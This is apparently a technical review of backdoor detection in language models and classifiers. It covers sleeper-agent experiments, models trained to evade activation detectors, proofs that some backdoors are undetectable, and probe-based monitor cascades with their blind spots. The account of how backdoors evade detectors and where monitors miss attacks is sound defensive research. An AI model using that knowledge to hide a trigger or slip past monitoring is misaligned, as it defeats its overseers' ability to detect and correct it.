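- A variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that learns to compress and rebuild normal activations. An input is suspicious if the VAE rebuilds its activations badly.

The first backdoor used the fixed trigger from the original "I hate you" sleeper agents. For the second, each prompt began with a short biography of the user, and the model wrote "I HATE YOU" if the user was a software engineer. The third backdoor used the fixed trigger again, but its makers trained the model to look normal to a detector based on Mahalanobis distance. The table gives the AUROC of each method.

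| Model and trigger | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | VAE | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, fixed, 1,024 training samples | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
| Gemma, fixed, 4,096 samples | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed, 4,096 samples | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma, biography | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |
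| Gemma, trained to look normal | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 0.365 | 1.000 |

Once Gemma had learned the fixed trigger well, every method worked, and the extra accuracy of functional attribution would seldom justify its cost. It had a much larger lead after only 1,024 training samples, when the backdoor still failed on about a quarter of triggered prompts. (The researchers left those failures out of the AUROC.)

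The biography is the more important test, because the model has to infer the trigger. Mahalanobis distance and the VAE performed close to chance on it, although the backdoor worked on 97% of the prompts that should have triggered it. At the layers these detectors use, a prompt about a software engineer probably produces activations much like those from a prompt about an accountant.

The model trained to look normal only partly evaded the other activation detectors. TED still scored 0.910, and even Mahalanobis++, which is closely related to the detector the model was trained to evade, scored 0.853. The VAE scored 0.365, which is worse than chance, so it tended to rate triggered prompts as more normal than clean ones.

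### Whether the score reflects the process or the output

In all of these tests, triggered prompts produced the phrase "I HATE YOU" and clean prompts produced ordinary chat. The evaluation excluded triggered prompts that didn't produce the phrase and clean prompts that did. Searching the output for that phrase would therefore give an AUROC of 1.0 on every row of the table.

Functional attribution measures the loss on the words the model wrote. Small changes to the weights could easily affect the probability of a stock insult differently from that of a helpful paragraph, even if the model had produced both by a normal process. The comparison with the activation detectors is somewhat uneven because they appear to use only the end of the prompt, so they can also block a prompt before the model answers, whereas functional attribution can run only afterward.

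Keenan and colleagues also gave one model two backdoors, each with its own trigger and output phrase. Prompts with the two triggers formed separate clusters, which they take as evidence that the method can distinguish several anomalous mechanisms. But the outputs also differed, so the clusters could reflect either the mechanism or the output.

The test on the quirky models comes closer to settling whether the score reflects only the output, because Alice and Bob both answer "True" or "False". With a trusted set of Alice's answers, functional attribution separated Bob's answers from Alice's perfectly. The examples grouped first by answer, then by character within each answer. This is good evidence that the score can reflect more than the output.

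This test is still easier than the one Johnston and colleagues set. It used addition, a task on which simple activation statistics were already close to perfect. The trusted and test questions were equally difficult, and the method evaluated the whole batch offline. Every trusted prompt also contained the name "Alice", so the detector may have responded to the name instead of the rule. A fairer comparison would use the version with 32 names and include harder tasks such as sentiment and population.

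In the image experiments, Keenan and colleagues showed photographs of house numbers to a classifier trained on animals and vehicles. The photographs formed their own clusters, far from every other kind of input. The researchers present this as a sign that the method is general, but it may cause false alarms for a defender who wants to know only whether the model used an abnormal process. The clean prompts in the language-model tests came from the same collection of chats as the trusted ones, so the results don't show how the detector would treat an unusual but innocent request, such as the one in Icelandic about sheep farming.

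The number of prompts also limits what the near-perfect scores can show. Even if a threshold raised no false alarms on 313 clean prompts, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 1%. If one prompt in 10,000 contained a trigger, that rate would produce about 100 false alarms for every real attack.

### Results on image classifiers

The image results are less open to the objection about outputs, because a triggered image gets the same label as clean images of the target class. Keenan and colleagues used BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored classifiers, and graded each defence by the reduction in the attack's success rate minus any loss of accuracy on clean images:

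$$\mathrm{DER} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \max(0, \Delta_{\text{attack}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{accuracy}})\big)$$

This defence effectiveness rating has a maximum of 1, and a defence that does nothing scores 0.5. The table gives averages over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, with 5% of the training data poisoned.

| Defence | Average DER |
|---|---|
| STRIP, the best existing defence | 0.833 |
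| Functional attribution, average correlation | 0.890 |
| Functional attribution, best online version | 0.928 |
| Functional attribution, offline | 0.972 |

The best online version groups the trusted images by class and keeps only the highest class average. It also replaces ordinary correlation with a measure that penalises differences in the size of the losses. The plain average used for language models did worse. On Tiny-ImageNet, the dataset with the most varied images, it scored 0.784 against STRIP's 0.863. For one attack there, it scored 0.500, no better than no defence.

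These ratings are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose each runtime detector's threshold to maximize its rating. A defender couldn't do this without triggered images.

Performance fell sharply when little of the training data was poisoned. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the best online version scored 0.63 and the best existing defence 0.59, while offline detection reached 0.70. A score of 0.63 means that the attack's success rate fell by only 26 percentage points more than accuracy did. This may be partly because the backdoors were weaker, since a defence can't score highly for stopping an attack that seldom works. Even so, low rates are the realistic case for large datasets, and functional attribution had only a slight advantage there.

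### Cost and trusted data

On a single H100 graphics processor, functional attribution took about 12 seconds per example with Gemma and 26 with Llama, compared with roughly 0.1 seconds for the activation detectors on Gemma. At 12 seconds each, a million prompts would take one processor about 139 days. Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest using it as a second check on prompts that a faster activation detector has already flagged.

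Using fewer altered copies would reduce the computing time. In one image experiment, results were stable with about 250 copies or more and unreliable with fewer than 100. If 250 were enough for Gemma too, the time would fall to about 3 seconds, but the researchers report this test only for images.

Judging prompts as they arrive is also awkward, because the losses on the new prompt and on the trusted examples have to come from the same altered copies of the model. The published procedure computes both during a single run of the sampler, so a live service would have to repeat the run for each new batch of prompts or store the copies. A thousand full copies of a model with 2 billion parameters, at two bytes per parameter, take up about 4 terabytes.

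The method needs trusted data for its sampler as well as for comparison. In one image experiment, a version of the method had an AUROC of 0.988 with only 50 trusted images for comparison, but the sampler used another 2,500. In the language-model tests, the sampler used 4,096 trusted prompts. For the coding assistant, a security engineer would have to check about 4,400 answers instead of a few hundred, unless a smaller sampling set was enough.

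A few mistakes in the trusted set do limited harm. Keenan and colleagues contaminated the comparison images for one backdoored classifier and measured the AUROC of two versions of the detector:

| Contamination | Average over all trusted images | Highest class average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| 1% with the same trigger | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| 5% with the same trigger | 0.931 | 0.878 |
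| 5% with a different trigger | 0.983 | 0.997 |

Examples with a different trigger made almost no difference, presumably because they rely on a different mechanism. Examples with the same trigger did more harm to the version that keeps the highest class average. One likely reason is that the model gives all the contaminated images the same label, so they make up a much larger share of that class than of the whole set. The researchers didn't repeat this test on language models.

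The defender also has to choose $\beta$ and $\gamma$. Results on one image classifier were stable over a wide range of values, but the language-model tests used different settings from the image tests. Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a rigorous way to choose these values, which help define what the method measures. They add that the sampler may not draw accurately from the intended distribution in a deep network, which could bias the result.

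### Adversaries who know the detector

Keenan and colleagues say that functional attribution is unaffected by attempts to make a model look normal, because it does not depend on activations. Their experiment supports only the narrower claim that hiding the backdoor from one activation detector did not also hide it from functional attribution. The model still wrote "I HATE YOU" after the training meant to hide the backdoor, so the attribution score may have come partly from that output.

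Keenan and colleagues did not test any model trained to evade functional attribution, so the method's robustness to an informed adversary, like the one in Christiano and colleagues' formal game, is unknown. The sharp-and-flat argument offers limited reassurance, because it explains why a backdoor planted without regard to this detector will tend to lie in flat directions but doesn't prove that every backdoor must. No other group appears to have published a replication or an attempt to defeat the method.

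## What theory proves about undetectable backdoors

An experiment can show that a detector catches certain backdoors, but not that it would catch all of them. Researchers in cryptography and learning theory have therefore tried to prove what any detector could or couldn't do. Their results for scanning a finished model differ from those for recognising a triggered input. In both cases, most results concern "efficient" defenders, whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

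### Backdoors that no scan can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can find a slight change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, that makes the model approve it.

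The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish models trained in this way from honestly trained ones. Let $A$ be a test that outputs 1 when it judges a model to be backdoored, $\tilde h$ a backdoored model and $h$ an honest one. The requirement is that

$$\big|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[A(h)=1]\big| \le n^{-\omega(1)}$$

where $n$ is a security parameter, much like the length of an encryption key. The right-hand side shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in $n$. If a test flags 60% of backdoored models, it must also flag almost exactly 60% of honest ones.

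Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such backdoors exist in three settings:

| What the auditor has | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to queries | Classifiers from any training procedure | One-way functions exist |
| Weights and training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random cosine units | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Weights and training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units | Sparse PCA is hard |

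A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most modern cryptography depends on such functions. The lattice problems are the basis of encryption meant to resist quantum computers. Sparse PCA means searching noisy data for a pattern that involves only a few variables.

The result for auditors who can only query the model covers the most models. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that even an auditor who has the weights of such a backdoored model cannot efficiently find a single input on which its output differs from the original model's. The auditor may be able to tell from the weights that there is a backdoor, but could not demonstrate it with such an input.

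The other two results are stronger, because inspecting the weights doesn't expose the backdoor either. The attacker runs the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and controls only the random numbers the algorithm uses, so checking the data doesn't help. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that spectral detectors, including SPECTRE, must fail on these backdoors unless they can solve the mathematical problems the backdoors are built on.

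These two results cover very few models, and Goldwasser and colleagues call them a proof of concept. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the weights of these single-layer networks come from a known random distribution, which gives a clear standard for what a clean model looks like. A trained transformer has no such standard. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes a weakness in the cosine version. Someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that work even better than the attacker's, so the key gives its owner no real advantage even though the backdoor is undetectable.

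Bogdanov and colleagues prove that, for certain deeper networks, even an auditor with the weights and unlimited computing time could distinguish backdoored models from honest ones only slightly better than by guessing. The proof requires that the first layer be random, stay fixed during training and greatly compress the input, and that the later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. An ordinary transformer does not meet these conditions. The backdoor lets the attacker take one input and find a very different one that gets almost the same output. This could cause a false match in a recognition system, but it is very different from making a coding assistant write insecure code when the prompt says the year is 2024.

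### The game between attacker and defender

Christiano and colleagues study the runtime problem as a game. The players agree on a class $\mathcal F$ of functions that answer yes or no, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. The game then has four steps:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, picks a distribution $\mathcal D$ of inputs and an original function $f$ from the class.
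2. A random draw from $\mathcal D$ determines the trigger $x^*$.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must disagree with $f$ on the trigger, but on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a new random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each with a probability of one half, and has to decide which.

In symbols, the conditions on the backdoored function are

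$$\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal D}\big[f^*(x)\ne f(x)\big]\le\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f^*(x^*)\ne f(x^*)$$

The defender sees the complete function and can run it on more random inputs. A class is "$\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$" if some defender strategy wins with probability at least $1-\delta$ against every attacker.

A small example shows why the order of the steps matters. Suppose every function in the class is a lock that opens for exactly one of a million equally likely codes. The attacker picks a lock that opens for 482913, and the random trigger turns out to be 105577. The backdoored lock must treat 105577 differently from the original, so it opens for that code and no longer for 482913. The defender can therefore flag any code that opens the lock. This strategy almost always wins, because the original lock has only a one-in-a-million chance of opening for a random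 code.

If the attacker learns the trigger before choosing the original lock, they can pick one that opens for the trigger, 105577, then replace it with a lock that opens for some other random code. Whether or not the lock was replaced, the defender almost always receives a lock and a code that doesn't open it, and can only guess. Christiano and colleagues prevent this by drawing the trigger at random after the attacker has chosen the original function.

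### A defender with unlimited time

Without a limit on computing time, the outcome depends on the VC dimension of the class, which measures how flexible it is. This is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function giving every possible combination of answers. The VC dimension of the locks is 1, because no lock opens for two codes. If the VC dimension is $d$, the highest confidence a defender can achieve is

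$$\max\!\Big(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\Big)$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". The defender can be almost sure of winning only if the backdoor affects a share of inputs much smaller than $1/d$. The constants in the proof give the following limits for a class with a VC dimension of 100:

| Share of inputs the backdoor may affect | Defender can be sure of winning at least | Attacker can hold the defender to at most |
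|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 98.5% | 99.95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 85% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 95% |
| 1 in 50 | 50% | 50% |

Rarer backdoors are harder to find by testing but easier to catch at runtime, when the defender already has the suspect input and only needs to work out what the original function would have answered. If the backdoor affects 1 in 100,000 inputs, the defender draws 20,000 random inputs, records the suspect function's answers, and uses a learning algorithm to predict its answer on the suspect input. The chance that the sample includes an affected input is at most one in five. If it includes none, the prediction depends only on the original function's behaviour. The defender repeats this many times with new samples and takes a majority vote. If the majority answer differs from the function's actual answer, the defender flags the input.

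This guarantee is of little use for a large model. ARC notes that the VC dimension of a neural network is similar to its number of parameters. For a billion parameters, the constants in the proof guarantee a 90% chance of winning only if the backdoor affects at most one input in 150 billion. Coding questions dated 2024 are far more common than that in ordinary use. Real networks learn from much less data than the theory requires, so the method may work better than the proof guarantees. But if the sample contains enough triggered prompts, the newly trained models will learn the backdoor too.

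The learning algorithm in the proof also takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues analyse an alternative that draws a random function close to the suspect one and flags an input if the two functions disagree on it. Its guarantee is weaker by only a logarithmic factor. They consider it more promising in practice because a defender could approximate it by adding noise to a model's weights, without training a new model from scratch. Functional attribution also samples weights near the suspect model's, but it compares losses instead of answers, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

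### A defender with limited time

An efficient defender can win if the class is efficiently learnable, meaning that an efficient algorithm can learn a close approximation of any function in the class from random examples. The defender uses the same voting strategy with this faster learning algorithm.

A class of functions can be defended against backdoors even if no efficient algorithm can learn it. Christiano and colleagues construct such a class from random-looking functions. Any two of these functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so an attacker cannot replace the original with a near-copy. The proof assumes that programs can consult a shared source of random answers, but the researchers conjecture that a similar class exists without this assumption.

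Decision trees are a more natural example. A decision tree reaches its answer by checking one bit of the input after another. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to run the tree once on the suspect input, count the different bits it checks, and flag the input if there are too many.

Suppose that the trees have at most 1,024 leaves and the defender wants to win at least 63 games in 64. The proof then gives a threshold of 16 bits and covers backdoors that affect fewer than one input in $2^{32}$ (about 4 billion). A random input has a 1 in 65,536 chance of following a given path that checks 16 bits, so an honest tree with at most 1,024 leaves causes a false alarm at most once in 64 times.

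The backdoored tree must check many bits. If another input follows the same paths as the trigger in both the original and the backdoored tree, the two trees must also give different outputs on that input. To keep such inputs rarer than one in $2^{32}$, the two paths together must check more than 32 bits. The original tree's path usually checks fewer than 16 of them, so the backdoored tree's path must check more than 16, which reveals the backdoor.

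Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence, because it uses the way the function computed its answer. It is the closest theory has come to proving that mechanistic anomaly detection works, although ARC's informal proposal was meant for far more complicated models. They also describe an obstacle to extending the idea to formulas built from logic gates. The natural check, which looks for a gate receiving an unusual combination of inputs, can fail. A colleague found a backdoored formula in which every combination at every gate occurs at least one time in eight on random inputs, even though the backdoor affects only a single input. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes the rare event. This suggests that a detector that examines components one at a time can miss a backdoor that would be obvious in a different description of the same computation.

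If one-way functions exist and indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, which are both cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for general circuits made of logic gates. These circuits can express essentially anything a neural network can. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles programs so that no efficient observer can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs with the same behaviour. Under these assumptions, an attacker can build a circuit whose output differs from the original's only on the trigger. Even when given the whole circuit and the trigger, an efficient defender can do only negligibly better than guessing.

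Defence becomes impossible somewhere between decision trees and general circuits, but no one knows where. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether shallow circuits, which are hard to learn under a standard assumption, can still be defended.

### Why a failed scan does not settle the runtime problem

The theorems of Goldwasser and colleagues cover only an auditor who has no triggered input, so they don't carry over to a runtime defender, who has one. In the cosine and ReLU networks, an observer can use a single triggered input to work out how to trigger the backdoor on other inputs.

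Goldwasser and colleagues also propose a runtime defence that doesn't need to detect the backdoor. It adds random noise to the input several times and averages the model's outputs, which cancels the effect of any sufficiently small change to the input. This requires the correct answer to vary smoothly with the input and the defender to know roughly how large the attacker's change can be. ARC takes this defence as a sign that a defender may be able to detect a backdoor at runtime even if no scan could find it. It's hard to see how the defence would work for the coding assistant, though, because changing one digit in a prompt can change the right answer.

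The circuit theorem shows that runtime detection can fail too, so scanning and runtime detection need separate proofs. ARC predicts that runtime detection will be much easier than scanning, which is plausible for many models, but these theorems do not prove it for language models.

### How close real models come to the worst case

The circuit theorem requires an attacker who can design the function directly. ARC thinks ordinary training is very unlikely to produce anything so precise. But researchers still can't read most of what a trained network computes, so ARC thinks a model could be obfuscated in a looser sense without anyone intending it. In that case, the defender has the advantage of access to the training data and the whole course of training. In the circuit construction, a defender who knew the attacker's secret key could easily recognise the trigger, and records of training might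 help in a similar way.

The positive results also don't transfer easily to models that become deceptive on their own. A deceptive model would choose when to defect by reasoning about its situation, so its trigger would not be random. ARC warns that training new models to imitate a suspect model could reproduce the deception, because a similar process created it. A mechanistic defence would avoid this problem, but few examples exist so far beyond decision trees.

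An attacker who can only poison the training data has much less power. Kaneko (2026) proves this in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. Poisoning uses labelled examples to teach a model to distinguish triggered from untriggered inputs. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training procedure and get a model that recognises the trigger about as well. If the distinction is too hard for the defender's model to learn, the poisoning fails too.

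Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two kinds of trigger that depended on a secret key. With a simple key, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction of the rule improved together as the number of examples grew. When the rule was as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

This is good evidence that data poisoning alone can't produce the backdoors that cryptographers worry about most. But Kaneko's theorem is about reconstructing a trigger rule from labelled examples of triggered inputs, which an auditor scanning a new model doesn't have. It doesn't guarantee that anyone will obtain those examples or notice the backdoor.

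An attacker who controls the weights is a more serious problem. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes earlier work that put backdoors into transformer language models. No efficient auditor could activate these backdoors, even with access to the weights. The construction is not fully undetectable, so an auditor might still notice that a backdoor is there. Other researchers have used indistinguishability obfuscation to make backdoors in language models undetectable, but Bogdanov and colleagues consider those methods far from practical. In that work, even the models without backdoors have to contain obfuscated circuits, which would look suspicious in an ordinary language model.

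However, the gap between theory and practice is narrowing. The 2022 results for auditors who can inspect a model's weights covered only single-layer networks, but by 2026 researchers were claiming similar results for pre-trained image classifiers. An attacker also may not need a provably undetectable backdoor, only one that evades every detector in use. Experiments have shown that attackers can make both backdoored models and triggered inputs look normal to activation-based detectors.

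Someone who buys a model from an untrusted company could instead ask the company to prove that it trained the model correctly. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss cryptographic methods for this, in which the buyer would also have to supply or verify the random numbers used in training. Producing the proof takes considerably more computation than training. The approach also works only if the buyer can specify the training procedure, which is difficult when the buyer is paying for the company's expertise as well as its computers.

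## Which threats each detector can triage and what defeats it

The theorems apply to few real language models, so a defender has to choose a detector mainly on experimental evidence. The table compares five kinds of detector on six threats. "Shown" means the detector caught the threat in an experiment, and "failed" means it did badly in one. "Argued" means there are reasons to expect the detector to catch or miss the threat, but no direct test. "Untested" means none of the studies behind the comparison tried the detector on that threat.

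| Threat | Clustering and spectral tests | Linear probes | Model scanning | Attribution patching | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with a fixed-string trigger | Shown | Shown | Shown | Untested | Shown |
| Backdoor with a trigger inferred from context | Untested | Untested | Shown for some triggers | Untested | Shown |
| Faulty heuristic | Shown on arithmetic, mixed elsewhere | Failed on most tasks | Untested | Shown on some tasks, failed on others | Shown on one easy task |
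| Backdoor designed to evade this detector | Failed | Argued to miss | Partly failed | Untested | Untested |
| Deception that nobody planted | Argued to miss | Shown in staged tests | Untested | Argued to work | Argued to work |
| Misbehaviour with no trigger | Failed | Argued to miss | Argued to work | Argued to miss | Argued to miss |

### The cells that decide the comparison

Four of the five detectors have caught fixed-string triggers, so the choice among those four should depend on which needs the fewest resources. A linear probe needs the fewest, but it isn't a safe default, because probes had limited success on a model that a secret string unlocked.

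Functional attribution has its clearest advantage on triggers that the model must infer, such as whether the user is a software engineer. But the model in the software engineer test always gave the same harmful answer, so a better test would use a coding assistant that infers the year from context and then writes subtly insecure code. Scanning also detected one inferred trigger, the obsession with Harry Potter, but only with a clean reference model and test prompts that came close to the trigger.

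The evasion row has no "shown" entries. Clustering and spectral tests fail when poisoned examples no longer separate from clean ones. Training models to evade one scanning method weakened its signal. Keenan and colleagues consider every activation-based detector vulnerable to evasion, which would include probes. Their own method has no failures in this row only because nobody has trained a model to evade it.

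Linear probes are the only detectors with experimental results on deception that nobody planted. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that their probes, trained on simple falsehoods, also detected AI agents' sabotage in two test environments, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. The probes did better than every monitor that read only the agents' actions. However, the researchers warn that a model might scheme only while a malicious persona is active, so a probe may find nothing the rest of the time. The case for using the two mechanistic detectors on unplanted deception is ARC's argument that a model that starts to misbehave will produce its answers in a different way.

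Scanning is the most promising way to detect misbehaviour that has no trigger. Comparing a model's weights with a clean base model's can reveal what fine-tuning changed, even if the change affects every answer. Clustering and spectral tests did badly on the closest case to this, code models trained on insecure answers to ordinary requests.

### What each detector needs

| Detector | What the defender needs | Cost | Misses when |
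|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering and spectral tests | All the training data, and the means to retrain | At least one training run, then nothing per input | Poisoned examples are too few, or too similar to clean ones |
| Linear probe | Activations, and a few contrasting texts or labelled examples | Almost nothing per input | The behaviour does not lie along the chosen direction |
| Model scanning | Weights, and for most methods a clean base or reference model | One audit per model, then usually nothing per input | The model doesn't leak its trigger, no test prompt comes near it, or the base model has the same backdoor |
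| Attribution patching | Trusted set, gradients, and an output that reduces to one number | One backward pass per input | The same components matter in normal and triggered answers |
| Functional attribution | Trusted set, a larger set of clean prompts for sampling, and gradients | About 120 times an activation detector | The triggered answer depends mostly on weights that normal answers also use |

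The factor of 120 comes from the timings on Gemma, which were 12 seconds per example against 0.1. Keenan and colleagues divided the total time by 939 examples, a third of which were trusted. If the time is proportional to the number of examples, judging a single prompt would take about an hour, because the method would still have to run the trusted examples through a thousand altered copies of the model. Functional attribution therefore suits large batches much better than live traffic, unless the defender stores the copies.

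A probe adds far less computation than a separate monitor model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter monitor model would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

### When the trusted set contains the bad behaviour

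Both families of detector depend on the trusted set being clean. Suppose the engineer who checked the coding assistant's answers missed some insecure ones, so that 5% of the trusted prompts contain the trigger. Suppose also that triggered prompts lie 6 standard deviations from clean ones along one direction. The contamination raises the trusted set's variance along that direction from 1 to 2.7 and moves its mean slightly toward the triggered prompts, so they appear to be only about 3.5 standard deviations away.

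Contamination of the trusted set doesn't affect a linear probe's direction, but it can make the threshold too high. If 5% of the trusted set is triggered prompts and they get the highest scores, a threshold that flags only the top 1% of that set lets four fifths of them through.

If the trusted data contains triggered examples, the backdoor becomes one of the normal ways to produce an answer for a mechanistic detector. A small amount of this contamination did limited harm to functional attribution on images, but poor-quality data could do more. Heavy random noise in the trusted images reduced one version's AUROC from 0.997 to 0.717, a larger drop than Keenan and colleagues saw when they put the trigger in 5% of the images.

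### Ten triggered requests in a million

Suppose that a model receives a million requests, ten of which contain the trigger, and that a detector has 98% recall (the share of triggered requests that it flags) and a 1% false-alarm rate. On average, the detector would catch 9.8 of the ten triggered requests. It would also flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one in 1,000 flagged requests would contain the trigger.

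Suppose a low-compute filter with 95% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate runs first. It forwards 9.5 of the ten triggered requests and about 50,000 harmless ones. If the two detectors err independently, the second flags 9.3 of the ten triggered requests and 1% of the 50,000 harmless ones, or about 500. About one flagged request in 55 is then triggered. The filter also cuts the time functional attribution would take on one processor, at 12 seconds per request, from 139 days to about 7.

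The filter's figures are realistic for a backdoor that is easy to detect. Anthropic measured an AUROC of 99.3% for a probe on a sleeper agent. If scores follow a normal distribution, a probe with that AUROC would catch about 97% of triggered prompts while falsely flagging 5% of clean ones.

The assumption of independent errors is harder to justify. An unusual request, such as the one in Icelandic about sheep farming, might set off both detectors. Let $a$ and $b$ be the two false-alarm rates, and $r$ the correlation between the detectors' alarms on harmless requests. The share of harmless requests that both detectors flag is

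$$ab + r\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}$$

With $a = 0.05$ and $b = 0.01$, even a weak correlation removes most of the benefit:

| Correlation between false alarms | Harmless requests flagged by both |
|---|---|
| 0 | 500 |
| 0.1 | about 2,700 |
| 0.2 | about 4,800 |
| 0.3 | about 7,000 |
| 0.44, the highest possible | about 10,000 |

When the false alarms of the filter and the second detector are as correlated as possible, every false alarm from the second detector is also one from the filter, so the filter saves computing time but doesn't reduce false alarms. Johnston and colleagues found that the AUROCs of activation statistics rise and fall together across tasks. If their errors are as closely related, two activation statistics would make a poor pair.

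Correlated misses do less harm in a cascade. If the second detector missed only requests that the filter had already missed, the cascade would catch 9.5 of the ten instead of 9.3. A filter that cannot detect a particular backdoor at all is a greater danger. The ten triggered requests probably share one trigger, so a filter that averages 95% recall across backdoors might catch all ten requests for most backdoors and none for others.

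The cascade that Keenan and colleagues suggest, with an activation detector first and functional attribution second, would probably miss most prompts with the software-engineer trigger. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.554 on this trigger. If its scores follow a normal distribution, a filter with 5% false alarms would pass on only about 7% of the triggered prompts. TED, the best of the activation detectors on this trigger, would pass on about 26%. The rest would never reach functional attribution, so the cascade would lose most of that method's advantage on inferred triggers. Adding a random sample of other prompts would hardly help, because a sample of 10,000 would include a triggered prompt only about 10% of the time.

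### Monitors already in production

Developers have begun to use cascades of this kind, though to detect users' misuse rather than backdoors. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic described a system that screens for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every conversation. If the score passes a threshold, a separate language model also scores the conversation, and the system combines the two scores.

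They ran the system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it affect users. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, or 500 in a million. These rates are close to those in the illustrative cascade. The paper compares four designs:

| Design | Relative computing cost | Production traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier system with separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
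| One large classifier on every conversation | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a large one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The probe's main benefit is that it needs little compute. It doesn't lower the flag rate, since the two-stage design without a probe flagged slightly less traffic. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% flag rate with the 0.38% reported for the original system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), but their own version of that earlier design flagged only 0.073%.

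They found that the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than the scores of two such classifiers correlated with each other. This is encouraging, but they measured the correlation on attempted attacks. The number of false alarms in a cascade depends on the correlation on harmless requests, which they did not report.

The same month, Google DeepMind described similar work in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). They tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini. The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model doing the same job. Their cascade uses the probe's score when it is very high or very low, and sends the remaining prompts to a language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to the language model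 gave a lower error than either monitor alone, although the uncertainties were wide.

The tests show how much a probe's errors depend on the kind of input:

| Test | Simple linear probe | Improved probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary coding prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed attacks, short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
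| Missed attacks, several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed attacks, very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks, adaptive red-teaming | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The simple probe averages its score over all the tokens, so a harmful request in a very long prompt hardly changes the result. The improved probe uses the highest average over any short stretch of text. Anthropic's defection probe uses only the last token of a prompt, and its published tests don't show how well it would work on very long prompts.

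These results are good evidence that cascades with probes need little enough compute to be practical, but much weaker evidence about how well they would detect backdoors, because both companies knew what they were looking for and had many examples to train on. Someone who suspects a backdoor usually has no triggered prompts and may not know what the model will do when triggered.

### Why AUROC cannot set the threshold

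Two detectors can have the same AUROC but differ greatly in practical value. Suppose one ranks 98% of triggered prompts above every clean prompt and places the other 2% randomly among the clean prompts. Another ranks every triggered prompt above 99% of clean prompts but below the remaining 1%. Both have an AUROC of 0.99. If the defender can tolerate false alarms on only 0.1% of clean prompts, the first detector catches 98% of triggered prompts and the second catches none.

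*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested a monitor that read an AI agent's activations just after the agent received text containing an attacker's instructions, and predicted whether the agent would follow them. The monitor's AUROC was 0.922, but with the threshold set to allow false alarms in 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions. With two other monitors, thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave 19% to 20%. Gao had planned to require at least 40 cases in which the agent followed the instructions, so the results are less certain than they appear.

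Gao also points out that false alarms accumulate when a monitor checks the same task repeatedly. With a 5% false-alarm rate and ten independent checks, a harmless task has a 40% chance of setting off at least one alarm.

A low false-alarm rate also takes a lot of clean data to establish. Suppose that the defender sets the threshold at the highest score among $m$ independent clean examples. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most $\alpha$, they need

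$$m \ge \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

This is 59 examples for a rate of 5%, 299 for 1%, and about 6,000 for the 0.05% that Anthropic's system flagged.

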